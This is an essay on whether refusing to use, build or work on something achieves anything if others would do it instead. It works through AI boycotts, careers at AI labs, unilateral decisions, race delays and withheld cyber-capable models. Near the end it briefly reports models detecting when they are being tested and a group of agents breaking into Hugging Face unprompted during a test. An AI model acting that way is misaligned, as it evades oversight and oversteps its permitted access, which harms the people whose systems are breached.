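At any moment an AI company has a fixed number of chips. When people want more computing time than those chips can supply, E_S is zero and ρ is 1. Price does little to ration that time, because most subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Companies ration it through usage limits and slower answers instead, so when one person logs off, someone else gets a faster reply or a higher limit.

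Such shortages were common in 2025. In March, OpenAI limited image generation because its chips were "melting", as its chief executive Sam Altman put it. In October, Microsoft told investors that it expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. A company can also use the computing time freed by one person's refusal for its own research. Someone who stops using a chatbot because they fear more powerful AI could then help, very slightly, to train it, and h′ would be larger than h.

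Over several years, capacity follows demand, because companies decide how much to build partly from forecasts based on past use. If demand limits construction, lower use leads to less building, and ρ falls well below 1. If electricity or chips are the limit, companies build as much as supplies allow, and ρ stays near 1 until the shortage ends.

Each new data centre adds a very large amount of capacity at once, and hardly anyone outside a company knows how close its forecasts are to justifying another one. Kagan's reasoning therefore applies, but less securely than it does to chickens. A few companies plan most of the capacity, and Hedden's exception could matter in that kind of market. Nobody can store an idle hour of computing, so it is lost, much like Richard's unsold T-shirts, and the only trace of one person's refusal is slightly lower usage in the company's records.

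For someone worried about electricity, h is already small. Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, counting cooling and idle machines but not the training of the model. Two months earlier, Altman had given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how OpenAI measured it. At those rates, twenty prompts a day for a year use between 1.8 and 2.5 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a two-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. Long tasks by AI agents use far more electricity than single text prompts.

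Budolfson would say that even this saving isn't real, because he thinks turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power the plants produce. But electricity is a poor example for him, because a grid stores very little energy and generators have to match demand from second to second. It therefore absorbs less of a change in demand than a butcher's shop does. A better reason to expect no saving is that, when the AI system is at capacity, another user's prompt will run on the same chips.

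### Money, user numbers and data

A person who cancels a subscription also stops paying, and the replacement rate ρ for that money is close to zero, even when other users take up all of the freed computing time. An AI company sells subscriptions at a fixed price to anyone who wants one, so nobody is waiting to take a departing subscriber's place. If a person cancels a $20 plan, the company loses $20 a month, with no grocer or wholesaler in between to absorb the change. The effect becomes lumpy again only when the company decides what to do with slightly less money.

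Consumers provide much of that money. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) puts consumer subscriptions at about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 percent at the beginning of 2026. For Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, the figure is about 20 percent. Consumer cancellations therefore affect a larger part of OpenAI's business than of Anthropic's.

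Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. They also estimated a price elasticity of about 4.6, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). At that elasticity, a 10 percent price rise would reduce the number of paying users by about 46 percent. This figure should not be used as E_D for AI as a whole. Egan and colleagues find that people care much more about having AI than about which company provides it, so the high elasticity probably reflects customers moving to rivals.

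Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI may save on computing when one of them quits, but investors may also lose some confidence in the company. A commenter in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks which effect is larger. The answer depends on whether OpenAI is trying to raise money. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the boycott as gaining attention just as OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. Nobody fills a departing user's place in the user count, since the count has no upper limit. But investors won't notice the loss of one person among more than 900 million weekly users, so the effect on them depends almost entirely on the small chance that one departure tips a trend.

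Users also supply training data. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't train models on their business customers' data, which may make consumers especially important for improving the models. One person's conversations are still easy to replace when millions of others ask similar questions. They matter more if they contain something rare, such as an expert's detailed corrections. Several big services let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, so a person can withhold the data and keep using the service. K is then close to zero, and even a very small h makes V positive.

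### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT is the largest attempted consumer boycott of an AI service so far. Activists started it in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported an early count of 17,000 people who said they had cancelled or pledged to, but called the numbers difficult to verify.

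The count rose sharply after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. At the beginning of March, the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later gave their figure as 2.5 million, about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. But these totals include people who only shared the campaign on social media. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that only one of the several boxes on the campaign's website was for having cancelled a subscription, and that the counter seemed to include everyone who had ticked any of them.

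In June the organisers said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). A sympathetic newsletter, *Raving Against the Machine*, says the campaign got more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. This is hard to believe if it means paid subscriptions. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) puts the 2.9 percent of Americans who pay for AI at roughly six million people. By the same conversion, only about five million Americans were paying OpenAI in April. The newsletter's figure makes more sense if it includes free users, people in other countries, or everyone on the counter.

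In an allied campaign, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, urged people to cancel subscriptions to several technology companies. His website displayed an estimate of $248 million in lost annual revenue, but that total depended heavily on how many visitors he assumed had cancelled. Fortune (2026) explained that he started from page views, assumed that 5 percent of visitors cancelled two subscriptions each, and counted $30 a month in lost revenue for each visitor who cancelled. If he had assumed 1 percent, the same method would have given about $50 million.

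Even an accurate count of cancellations would overstate the campaign's effect, because many of the people who pledged to cancel would have left within a year anyway, and the campaign only made them leave sooner. The Chinese report gives OpenAI's retention as 77 percent after one month and 45 percent after a year, the best of the four big providers. People who only shared the campaign may also have had some influence. McMullen and Halteman cite evidence that people copy the purchases they see others make, especially when they are unsure what to choose. But these effects belong in R, and adding them to the cancellations would be misleading.

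The card data give some clues about where the users went, but not why they cancelled. Anthropic's share of American consumers tripled to 0.5 percent between January and April 2026, which Faisal links to the release of its Claude 4.6 models. On Faisal's scale, the increase is very roughly 700,000 people, which happens to match the number of pledges. But the release and the boycott fell in the same months, and Egan and colleagues find that people often switch when a major new model comes out. Some of the new customers may also have kept paying OpenAI.

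Evidence on how many users AI services take from each other is mixed. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that paying for several services at once is common but has become less so as the leading models have improved. Research described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business used app-store data on seven AI assistants up to December 2025. It found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from each other. The two findings are compatible if people try new free apps without deleting the old ones but are less willing to pay for more than one. Few people seem to move outside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose combined usage share was around 85 percent in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026, according to *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* by Fideres, an economic consultancy.

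Whether switching achieves anything depends on what the user objects to. If they object to Brockman's donations, moving to Claude takes money away from OpenAI, and nobody replaces it. If they object to AI's electricity use or the overall speed of its development, they have replaced their own demand by switching, and ρ is about 1 even before anyone else reacts. Only someone who gives up AI altogether, like Cecile's "AI vegan", withdraws demand from the whole market. That person also loses whatever the service was worth to them, so K is larger than for someone who changes providers.

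## Whether a job left vacant is filled

An employer whose first choice turns down a job can usually offer it to the next candidate. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the difference a person makes in a job is therefore the gap between what they would do in it and what the next candidate would do. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. If she declined, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine, so Sophie would save one extra life a week. She could instead earn $150,000 a year in another job and give away two thirds of it. MacAskill thinks this would do far more good, because whoever took that job in her place would probably give away very little.

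### Oil engineers and wheat traders

MacAskill extends the argument to some harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is an engineering job at a petrochemical company. Someone else would take the job if she didn't, and MacAskill sees no reason to expect that person to cause fewer carbon emissions than she would. Emissions harm everyone slightly, wherever they come from, so nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. In the formula, ρ is 1, h equals h′ and K is the value of the donations, so V is negative. MacAskill compares her with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

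MacAskill also limits his argument. Even if a trader who speculates on wheat does no more harm overall than her replacement would, she makes different trades and so harms different people. MacAskill thinks her donations would then have to do much more good than her trades do harm. He does not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing or drug dealing, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do the work. He grants that George the chemist has a strong reason to refuse the weapons job, since it would betray his commitments, but he thinks many graduates have no such commitments. Idealists in lucrative jobs may also burn out, or pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money instead of donating it.

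The petrochemical example has a weakness that MacAskill doesn't discuss. Sophie saves ten lives and the runner-up nine because the charity is good at choosing staff. An oil company that chooses equally well will also get more out of Sophie than out of the runner-up, which could well mean more oil. If so, h is larger than h′ and her refusal does some good, unless she would have held back on purpose, as Schindler did.

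### When the post stays empty

Some employers wouldn't hire a replacement. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires every qualified person it can find. The firm would have hired any other qualified candidate anyway, so nobody replaces a person who declines, and ρ is zero.

A commenter on Kuhn's essay replied that the firm's hiring standard can change. Firms hire people who will make them money, and a new trader can make more when the industry is less crowded. As people leave finance, firms can profit from slightly weaker candidates and gradually lower their standard. ρ is then above zero, even though no firm sets out to fill a particular vacancy.

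For ordinary employers, Kuhn uses the same economics as in the market for eggs, but the two elasticities swap places, because a person who refuses a job withdraws supply instead of demand. If E_S now measures how strongly workers respond to pay and E_D how strongly employers do,

ρ = E_S / (E_S + E_D)

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the thesis on ethical careers, commented that one more willing worker typically adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job, which implies that ρ is also between 0.2 and 0.8.

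Todd and MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that did much to spread the replaceability argument. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for having sometimes presented it too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary, he wrote, and the best candidate may be much better than the second best. Even if replacement halves a person's effect, the harm that remains is still large when the job is very harmful. Todd also worried that the argument had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

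Another of his reasons, also given in his thesis, was that a replacement leaves a gap elsewhere. Suppose the runner-up for Sophie's charity post would otherwise save four lives a week at a clinic. If Sophie refuses, the charity saves one fewer life a week and the clinic four fewer, a total loss of five before counting whatever good she does elsewhere. If the clinic then finds someone who saves three, the loss falls to two, plus whatever that person's old employer loses. The chain continues until a post is filled from outside the field or stays empty.

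Harmful work follows the same pattern. If an oil company fills Sophie's post with an engineer from a rival, and the rival can't replace that engineer, the industry has still lost an engineer, even though Sophie would see only that her post had been filled.

### The good an extra doctor does

Gregory Lewis, who trained as a doctor, tried to measure these effects in British medicine in *How many lives does a doctor save?* (2015). He counts in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life, and treats about 30 of them as one life saved.

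1. He estimates that medicine gives each person in Britain about seven extra healthy years. Multiplying by 62.6 million people and dividing by about 172,000 doctors gives up to 2,600 QALYs per doctor, or about 90 lives over a career.
2. One more doctor does less good than the average doctor, because the health service already has people doing the most valuable work. Three ways of estimating the effect give between 645 and 950 QALYs, and Lewis settles on 760, or 25 lives.
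3. One more person willing to be a doctor doesn't add a whole doctor. Todd, who wrote this part, estimates that it adds 0.6 of a doctor, with the other 0.4 displacing somebody else.
4. The people displaced are probably less skilled than average. If they come from the bottom tenth, the total gain is equivalent to about 0.8 of an average doctor, which is about 600 QALYs or 20 lives.

Todd seems to have reversed two figures in the third step. He assumes that E_D is 0.5 and E_S is 0.75, which makes the increase 0.4 of a doctor and the displacement 0.6. Swapping them changes the result less than it otherwise would, because he assumes that the displaced doctors achieve only 55 percent as much as an average one. With the figures corrected, the gain is 0.67 of an average doctor, or about 510 QALYs.

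Lewis's later revisions matter much more. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, updated in 2023, he uses a similar unit and starts from 2,100 healthy years per doctor. The figure falls to 200 for one additional doctor, and to 100 once he allows for other influences on health, such as wealth and education. The association between doctors and health behind that last figure is not statistically significant. He then allows for the work of nurses and other staff, and for the fixed number of medical school places, which means another applicant would take any place left free. His final guess is about one healthy year for each year of work, or one or two lives over a career.

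Because the number of medical school places is fixed, someone who never applies is easier to replace than a qualified doctor who leaves. But Lewis writes that even when he left clinical practice, the remaining doctors took over the most important work he would have done and dropped their own least important tasks. Colleagues can therefore replace most of the value of someone's work even if the employer hires nobody.

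### Selling drugs on the street

Criminologists have faced the same question about offenders who go to prison. A review by the US National Academies uses the term incapacitation for the crimes that prison prevents by physically isolating offenders, and notes that most research on punishment and crime leaves out drug offences. Imprisoning a burglar stops him from burgling houses and doesn't create an opening for another burglar. When a drug seller goes to prison, however, his customers still want to buy, and a new seller can start quickly because the work needs little training and pays cash.

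Anne Piehl and John DiIulio calculated in 1995 that imprisonment generally costs less than the crimes it prevents. But they put the benefit of jailing a drug dealer at zero, reasoning that somebody else would make the sales. The economist Eric Rasmusen objected to that figure in *Piehl and DiLulio on whether Prison Pays; Drug Dealers* (2004).

Some evidence supports Rasmusen. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated that the roughly $10 billion a year the United States spent on imprisoning drug offenders almost paid for itself by reducing the health costs and lost productivity caused by drug use, according to NBER's *Favorable Effects of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2002). If new sellers had fully replaced the jailed ones, drug use should hardly have fallen. But long sentences may also deter other people from selling, and a dealer who simply quits has no such effect. For that dealer, ρ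 is probably close to 1. The replacement excuse is therefore about as accurate in drug dealing as in any trade, yet MacAskill lists drug dealing among the careers he won't defend.

### Researchers at AI labs

Senior AI researchers are much harder to replace than street sellers. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company has little reason to offer that much if the next candidate is nearly as good. Few people have experience training the largest models, and higher pay can't produce many more of them within a year. In the short run, therefore, E_S is small and ρ is low for the field as a whole.

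A leading lab can still fill a vacancy by hiring from a weaker competitor. The competitor may then be left with the empty post, so a researcher who quits out of worry about the leader may mostly slow down the competitor. The leader's remaining staff can also take over the most promising parts of the work, as Lewis's colleagues did, and the lab can spend the salary it saves on chips. Junior posts with many qualified applicants are more like places at medical school, where one person's refusal mainly changes who gets in.

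How much the next hire would differ depends on the post. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, a worried researcher and an equally skilled unworried one will probably build much the same model, so h′ is close to h. The researcher's convictions matter more in a post that involves judgement about how a model should behave. For example, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI catastrophe, joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and another candidate might have designed it quite differently.

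### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, made the opposite choice and announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He also argued that researchers at the labs see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

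Losing Coxon's labour probably made little difference to Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. If his leaving did much good, it was through other people's reactions, which belong in R. His post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

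Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. At most, Coxon sped up something that had already begun. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic had raised the idea of a slowdown in June and Altman in July, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition on pacing development.

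Warnings are replaceable too. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements with much the same message, and suggests that Coxon's warning spread further partly because the public had turned against data centres that spring. Lichtenberg adds that ideas can spread because people copy each other, so a large audience doesn't make a claim more credible. Someone who resigns in protest will probably get an audience closer to Sharma's than to Coxon's, and most people who leave quietly will have none.

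Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account while keeping their jobs, so employees can say such things without resigning. But they were responding to his resignation, and leaving gave people a reason to believe him that they didn't have for the others. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

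Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams, he objected to the race itself and had come to think that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He urged other researchers to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. That is a more modest request than asking every worried employee to quit, and it could achieve more than a single resignation, because a lab that can replace one researcher by hiring from a rival would struggle to replace several hundred at once.

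### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios. When a lab hands a departing researcher's work to a model, nobody leaves another job to take it over, so there is no chain of vacancies and no rival loses anyone. The lab does need chips to run the model and may have to take them from other work. For tasks that models do well and cheaply, ρ will approach 1, and refusing to do them will achieve very little.

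People will matter more in the tasks that models still do badly. If those tasks include deciding which experiments are worth running, a few researchers may each direct work that once took a team, and h for those researchers will rise.

The replacement could also be worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Coxon told Mills that models detect when they are being tested. If a careful person leaves and the lab gives the work to AI agents that it can't reliably monitor, h′ may be larger than h, which is a reason for that person to stay.

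Automation also weakens what staff can do together. A lab that depends on a few hundred people who are hard to replace has to take their threats to leave seriously, but it can ignore them once models do most of their work. Fewer employees will see what the lab is doing and be able to warn the public. Researchers who would refuse only as a group therefore have a reason to organise while the lab still needs them.

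## How soon another would do it, and what the delay is worth

A company that decides not to build something has to consider the chance that at least one rival will, which can be high even if each rival is unlikely to. If each of ten rivals has an independent 10 percent chance of building it, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent, by the formula given earlier for replacement craftspeople, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

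That figure depends on the rivals deciding independently. If all ten followed the result of the same safety test, they would all act or all hold back, and the chance that anyone acts would be only 10 percent.

### The most optimistic party decides

The same thing can happen when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several parties who can each take some step alone. Each cares only about the common good and acts if it estimates that the step would do more good than harm. The estimates contain random errors, and it takes only one party to act, so the step goes ahead whenever the highest estimate of its net benefit is above zero, even if the average is well below. This "unilateralist's curse" resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated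 the item's value.

Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party then mistakes the step for a good one about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one party makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four parties and 82 percent with ten. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

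The curse partly supports the replacement excuse, because if many parties can do something harmful, one of them probably will. But it also gives whoever is about to go first a reason to hesitate, because if others could have acted and chose not to, the first party's estimate of the step's value is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party should ask what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In their example, a party on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two parties, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

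*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that parties who allow for their own fallibility mostly escape the problem. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone have often been right, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice.

One of their cases shows how the excuse can go wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and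 left the Manhattan Project.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to take part. If a pause in AI development needs every developer to join, the developer least in favor of it can block it.

### How much time one developer's absence buys

Even when somebody else is certain to act, they may act later. Suppose n developers are trying to build the same dangerous system, and each succeeds at a constant rate of λ a year. Together they succeed at a rate of nλ, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(nλ) years. If one developer leaves, the wait becomes 1/((n − 1)λ). The difference is

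delay = 1/((n − 1)λ) − 1/(nλ) = 1/(n(n − 1)λ)

If λ is 0.5, each developer working alone would take two years on average. If one of two developers leaves, the delay is one year. If one of five leaves, it is about five weeks, and if one of ten leaves, it is about eight days. The delay shrinks roughly with the square of the number of developers, so abstaining achieves much less when there are many of them.

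If one developer is far ahead, the delay depends on which one leaves. Suppose the five developers still have a combined rate of 2.5, but the leader's rate is 2 and the others' rates are 0.125 each. If the leader leaves, the average wait rises from 0.4 years to 2 years, a delay of 19 months. If one of the others leaves, the delay is about eight days.

These formulas treat success as random and don't account for how far each developer has already got. If progress is instead steady and predictable, the leader's departure would delay the result by the length of its lead, and the departure of any other single developer wouldn't delay it. In both cases, the delay is shorter if rivals hire the departing developer's staff and longer if they had been relying on its ideas. For example, a follower four months behind might need much more than four months to get there without a leader to follow.

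### How often scientists duplicate each other's work

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the evidence and finds that most research would not soon have been done by somebody else. Famous exceptions include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both arrived at. In several fields, the chance that another team publishes the same idea at about the same time is only 2 to 3 percent. If the chance were the same in each later year, an idea its discoverer dropped would have a 54 to 67 percent chance of remaining unpublished 20 years later.

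Important ideas attract more people. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of duplication is 10 percent instead of 2 or 3, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that ideas are least likely to have a second discoverer when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. A particular trick for training a model might be such an idea, but powerful AI is not, since its importance is obvious and many companies are working on it.

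Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which teams independently completed the same protein structure before either had published it. About 5 percent of projects were in such a race. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed estimated, on average, a 27 percent chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper, but the rate in the data was 3 percent.

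This fear can make the work worse. Hill and Stein found that teams in the most competitive races finished about two months sooner and did significantly lower-quality work, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). A developer who expects a rival to act sooner than it will may therefore cut corners when there is little need to rush.

### Models and tools that developers held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy within months and decided not to release it. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a copy that they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. OpenAI published the full model in November. Leahy's restraint didn't keep a copy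 from becoming public, because another team was willing to release one.

OpenAI had already told everyone that the method worked and roughly how to repeat it. Withholding a model after announcing what it can do gives rivals a good reason to build one, which probably shortens the delay.

The delay was longer for face search. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a tool to identify people from photographs and had decided not to release it. Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, later collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold such a tool to the police, as the New York Times revealed in January 2020. Other large companies had also held back, and a small one could build the tool only after several years of progress in face recognition. But Congress had made little use of the delay, since the United States still had no federal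 law on face recognition when the Times published its report.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make better use of a delay. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

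OpenAI came close almost at once, releasing GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts the two models' advances in hacking ability among the largest the institute had ever measured. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, so rivals had a higher level to match.

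GPT-5.5 is a closed model, which people can use only through OpenAI's service, where the company can monitor them and block requests. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, so its developer can't take it back. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the world had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

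Since then, the evidence has varied by task. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came behind both on a test of exploiting flaws. Z.ai held the model's weights back for two weeks and gave selected security companies access first. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did much worse on exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers found Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

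### How far behind the followers are

The leading American labs are so close that their order can change within weeks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later and scored 156.6. These differences are well within the margin of error. However, the scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have a stronger one it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

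Open-weight models are further behind, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Besides AISI, the main sources are Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each compares a new open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between the two.

| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
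|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | Average, reported October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average, January–May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, reported October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The true gap may be wider than the general figures show. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could be nearer eight. The figures for hacking also don't show a steady trend. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's small lag did not mean open-weight models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3,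 which launched in August, level with models from early 2026, before either Mythos or GPT-5.5 came out.

All these figures measure how long a follower takes to catch up while the leader keeps developing models. They are a reasonable guide to how much delay a leader would cause by withholding a finished model, but they may understate the delay from not developing one.

### What the time is good for

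A delay is worth most when someone has a use for it. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had created working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A few months' head start therefore does little good unless the fixes reach people's computers before it ends.

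Safety research may need more time than that, and how useful the time is depends on which models researchers can study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

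We have to weigh this against the benefits that arrive late. If a replacement supplies the same benefits as the original, K is only the loss from waiting for them, which can still be large. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. A five-week delay would then lead to up to six million more deaths. The real number would be lower if new treatments took years to reach everyone or if AI couldn't cure most diseases.

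Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average and would have 1,400 if the launch succeeded. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. So the conclusion depends heavily on how long AI could extend life. It also depends on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom adopts that view for this paper, and he notes his own earlier argument that very long delays could be worthwhile if we also count future generations.

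Bostrom then accounts for safety improving while we wait. In one of the models he cites, we should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the chance of dying from something else that year. Suppose a launch now has an 80 percent chance of success and the yearly risk of dying from other causes is 1 percent. We should wait if a year's research would raise the chance of success to 82 percent, an improvement of 2.5 percent, but launch if it would raise it only to 80.4 percent, an improvement of 0.5 percent. In most of Bostrom's own cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

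The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this case for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is arguing for "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the people now alive whose life expectancy Bostrom is trying to increase, but he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Spending a lead just before the danger

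If safety research is most useful on advanced models, the leader should not stop early. Some supporters of a pause propose that it keep its lead until just before AI becomes dangerous, then use the lead to make its models safe. A lab that is 12 months ahead could stop for 11 months and still be first. It would not need an agreement with anyone, and it would be studying the models most similar to the dangerous ones. Bostrom proposes a similar plan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

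A lab will find it hard to time a pause because nobody knows when the dangerous point will come. Suppose the lab has a four-month lead and the point is equally likely to fall in any of the next 24 months. If it chooses in advance which four months to pause, there is a one in six chance that they will include the point. If it pauses too early, rivals catch up and may pass the point at full speed, although the lab can still use and share what it has learned. If it pauses too late, the harm may already have happened. Faster chips can also arrive during the pause, so that capabilities jump when training resumes.

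Warning signs could narrow the range. In July 2026, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Two months later Amodei estimated that a similar group could be capable of taking over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. Even that estimate spans six months, which is longer than most of the general leads Epoch AI has measured over open-weight models and much longer than the gaps between the leading labs' public models.

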